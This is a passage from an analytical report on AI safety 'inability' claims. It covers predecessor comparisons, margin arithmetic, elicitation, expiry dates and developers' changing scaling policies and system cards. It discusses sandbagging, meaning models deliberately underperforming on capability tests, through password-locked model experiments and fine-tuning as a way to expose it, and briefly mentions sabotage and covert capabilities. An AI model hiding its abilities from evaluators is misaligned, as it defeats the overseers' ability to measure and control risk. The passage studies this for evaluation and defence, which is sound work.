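| The claim expires on a stated date, or earlier if a listed event occurs | A schedule for retesting and a plan for withdrawing the model | Harm could come before the retest, and nobody can recall public weights |

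The side-claim about post-training will fail most often, because developers now improve their models largely by changing how they post-train them. Even minor changes count, such as the more precise arithmetic that raised a model's ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. A model that differs only in being trained on slightly newer text might satisfy the side-claim. A flagship model with a new round of reinforcement learning would not, and its developer would have to run the full tests. The list of teachers would then matter less, since a direct test measures whatever a teacher has added, but the developer would still need the side-claims about token budgets, elicitation and expiry.

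The curve showing performance at different token budgets has to come from the new model. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so an early plateau in a predecessor's performance is weak evidence that the new model will also plateau early.

For elicitation, Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators watch public leaderboards for techniques that others use to get more out of similar models. They concede that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret, and that a government might have a private database of security flaws to train on. They therefore propose setting the danger threshold low enough that a modest improvement by an attacker would still be harmless.

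An expiry date makes a developer decide in advance when old evidence stops counting. Goemans and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to keep a model on the market, so a developer that waits for a problem before deciding will probably find reasons to keep selling. The claim should also list events that would end it sooner, such as a new checkpoint, much better scaffolding, or the release of a stronger model that others could use as a teacher.

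### How large the margin has to be

Suppose the developer cannot rule out that a change in post-training is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the centre of Epoch AI's estimates for the first reasoning models. The predecessor then has to be far enough below the threshold to absorb that gain as well as the growth in pretraining compute:

log-odds(old) ≤ log-odds(threshold) − *b* × log₁₀(*K* × *G*)

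Here *K* is the growth in pretraining compute, *G* is the largest compute-equivalent gain the developer must allow for, and *b* is the slope of the curve. In the example, *b* is 1.4, *K* is 1.2 and the threshold of 40% has log-odds of −0.41. With *G* at 10, the margin is 1.4 × log₁₀(12) = 1.51. The predecessor's log-odds must therefore be at most −1.92, a success rate of 12.8%. If the predecessor's true rate were 20%, the successor's would be 53%.

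The measured score must be even lower because the test has a limited number of tasks. With 100 independent tasks, the developer can be 95% sure that the predecessor's true success rate is no higher than 12.8% only if it solved 7 or fewer.

| Gain to allow for | Highest true success rate for the predecessor | Most successes in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 23.4% | 16 |
| 10× | 12.8% | 7 |
| 100× | 3.5% | 0 |

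The predecessor in the example solved 20 tasks, so it fails in every row. After allowing for chance, its score leaves room for an unexplained gain of only about 2×.

A factor of ten is not a safe upper limit either. Epoch AI's range went up to 100, and its estimates came from mathematics and science. On Irregular's easy FrontierCyber tasks, the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would correspond to a factor of about 48 on this slope, though some of that rise may have come from more pretraining.

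A test with too few tokens makes the required margin even larger. In AISI's illustration, a larger token budget raised a model's success rate from 5% to 30%, a gain of 2.10 in log-odds. If the developer had to allow for that on top of the tenfold gain, the predecessor's true success rate could be no higher than 1.8%, and showing this would require it to fail about 170 tasks in a row. Adding the two gains counts some of the benefit twice, because estimates of the gain from reasoning training include longer thinking. A developer can avoid needing the extra margin by testing with a large budget.

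Testing the new model directly is much less demanding. The developer no longer has to guess *G* for the training it has already done, and up to 31 successes in 100 would support the claim that the true rate is below 40%. If the developer plans to publish the weights and someone could later add a tenfold gain by fine-tuning, the limit drops to 8 successes.

The margin also affects how long the claim can last. Anthropic informally estimated in 2024 that post-training improvements are worth a factor of 3 a year. At that rate, a tenfold margin would last about 25 months. But a better teacher model could use up the whole margin in one step, so the claim needs to list the events that could invalidate it as well as an expiry date.

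### Fine-tuning the predecessor as a preview

A developer could try to replace the guess about *G* with an experiment by fine-tuning the predecessor on dangerous tasks and measuring how much it improves. The result would be a good forecast if fine-tuning brought out everything that the next round of reasoning training could.

Anthropic treated fine-tuning as a standard precaution in a 2024 post that sketches safety cases for stronger models. The hypothetical developer in the post fine-tunes the model on the test itself wherever possible and reads transcripts of failed tasks to check that the model was trying. The developer also tests several sizes of the model, because a sudden drop in score at a larger size could be a sign of sandbagging.

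To measure how well fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform a task properly only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Because they knew the score with the password, they could measure how much of the lost performance each method recovered.

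Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to fully recover an ability that the researchers had locked with a password. Fine-tuning on one task also restored abilities on other tasks, including some locked with different passwords. When the researchers had no examples and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good examples, which is a serious limitation for abilities that exceed those of the people writing the examples.

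These results are encouraging about sandbagging, but a password lock is an artificial weakness that the researchers created by fine-tuning, so more fine-tuning may remove it unusually easily. A model that underperforms for other reasons could be harder to unlock. Goemans and colleagues describe one such case, in which a model can't learn from the testers' solutions but could succeed with its own strategy, which the testers had not considered.

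The more basic problem is that every locked model already had the ability that testers tried to recover. The next round of reasoning training may create an ability that the predecessor lacks, as seems to have happened when Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models on problems slightly too hard for them. Testers would then have nothing to recover from the predecessor.

Fine-tuning can also fail to produce a gain that the base model is capable of. In the s1 experiment, the improvement depended on which 1,000 examples the researchers chose, and testers may not have the right ones.

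A fine-tuned predecessor therefore gives a lower bound on what its successor will be able to do, so a high score is a clear warning, but a low score rules out little beyond the training that the testers tried. The test becomes more informative as that training more closely resembles the method planned for the next model. A developer could briefly train the predecessor with the new reinforcement-learning method, on tasks that include hacking, and repeat the test at several stages. If the score was still rising when training stopped, the developer would know not to rely on the predecessor. A flat curve would be better evidence of inability than ordinary fine-tuning could supply, but it might not hold for a longer run or a better base model.

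### What replaced the compute multiple

Anthropic no longer uses a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements, to decide when a model needs a new assessment. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a further analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report.

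This trigger depends on what a model can do, so it can catch gains from reasoning training and distillation that a count of pretraining compute would miss. But Anthropic gives no number or test for "significantly" and decides for itself whether a model meets the trigger. It also needs good measurements of the new model to decide, so the trigger is useful only if somebody has already done much of the testing.

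By July, Anthropic had changed the comparison. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a new model triggers a separate analysis only if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed, whether in a Risk Report, a system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) or elsewhere. The reference point can move up with each release, so a series of small improvements might never trigger a separate analysis, although the next Risk Report has to cover all of the company's public models. A Risk Report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so its evidence may be about seven months old when the next one appears.

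Both versions of the policy allow Anthropic to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Anthropic could therefore still use a predecessor argument. The justification should include the side-claims about post-training and teachers, though the policy does not specifically require them.

Other companies have also moved away from fixed multiples. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, along with updates and distilled models that turn out unexpectedly capable. In its 2025 revision, Google dropped the sixfold figure and aimed for tests that raise an alert when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. This is the right thing to test for, but evaluators can do so only by making the kind of forecast that failed for o1.

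### Direct tests and comparisons in the Opus 5.5 system card

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it argued that the model was below two thresholds, one for biological and chemical weapons and one for AI research.

A model reaches the weapons threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's. Anthropic has in mind world-leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached it.

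In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic supports its CB-2 claim with tests of the new model, but interprets the results by comparing them with those of Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. The two models were released only three weeks apart.

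Comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 is considerably better than inferring its ability from pretraining compute. Anthropic measured both models, so a jump from reasoning training should show up in the scores. But the conclusion about Opus 5.5 can be no more secure than the one about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reached with some uncertainty, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model. In June, the company had called the same judgement about Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5.1 may be close to the threshold, so even a modest difference between it and Opus 5.5 could matter.

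An inability claim based on a weakness, such as those that kept these models below CB-2, should include an attempt to train the weakness away. If a model checks its work badly or does more than the task needs, further training might soon fix the problem, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's poor instruction-following. The weakness may last if the model lacks knowledge or judgement that only a few specialists have.

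The research claim uses a different kind of evidence. Under version 3.4 of the policy, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold each year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

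On the first condition, Anthropic again compares Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 and judges it to be at or slightly above that model's level but far from able to replace the staff. On the second, the company reports that its internal measures do not show a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Those measures are direct evidence about the company's pace, but they do not test the new model, because a model that staff have only just begun to use could not yet have affected the pace of research much. The measures therefore need to be accompanied by a forecast.

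In outside testing, METR (2026) examined whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing Opus 5.5, and whether using the model would do so now. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. METR had access for ten business days, used five tasks for its capability tests and did not set out to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The check is useful but too small to replace a full assessment.

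Anthropic also compared new models with a stronger one in other 2026 releases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's research abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts the logic of treating similar models alike but complains that the model scored near the maximum on the autonomy tests. Two models with almost the same score near the top of a test can have very different abilities, so it is hard to support a claim that the new model is no better than the last one. That claim needs tests on which the new model has room to score higher.

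### Are inability claims ending?

In early 2025, some evaluators expected these arguments to stop working soon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Models were improving too quickly for the tests to keep up. Lab-Bench, a set of biology questions, came out in July 2024. By September, o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that experts scored with internet access.

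The prediction was largely right about helping novices with biological weapons. OpenAI began to treat its models as High in biology in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. The same tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Longer studies had not resolved the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The same happened with hacking that month, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in that area.

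Anthropic was still making inability claims in September 2026. It had given up the claim that its models could not help with known weapons, and now claimed that they could not replace the experts needed for new ones. A developer can keep moving to a more demanding threshold, but each move adds to the harms that an inability claim no longer rules out. The new thresholds are also harder to test, because very few people have the skills that the model is supposed to lack.

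The case for keeping inability claims is much better for weaker models. Anthropic (2026) put Claude Sonnet 5 below the research threshold because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This resembles the old argument from size, but it compares measured scores instead of the number of weights, so a small model made capable by distillation would not go unnoticed. The argument holds as long as Mythos 5 was below the threshold and the evaluations cover the abilities that matter.

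A claim about one specific harm can also hold when a general one fails. According to thezvi, Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and the model could not chain exploits as Mythos 5 could. But it was much closer to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8 on dangerous tasks, and thezvi doubts that holding back such training will work for long. Leaving out dangerous training may give a developer some time, but the developer still has to test what the model learnt from the rest of its training.

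Anthropic's safety arguments already give inability a smaller role. Under its policy, a case against sabotage by a misaligned model can rely heavily on the model's limitations when the risk first becomes plausible, but Anthropic expects to add other evidence later. The misalignment argument in its August *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, and only one, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is about inability. The company also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

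Shlegeris was therefore right about the most capable models and the harms that developers worried about in 2025. Inability can still support the release of a weaker model, or rule out a particular harm for a few months, if the developer has tested the model itself with enough tokens and adequate elicitation. If the developer cannot show inability, the safety case has to rest on safeguards or on the model's behaviour.
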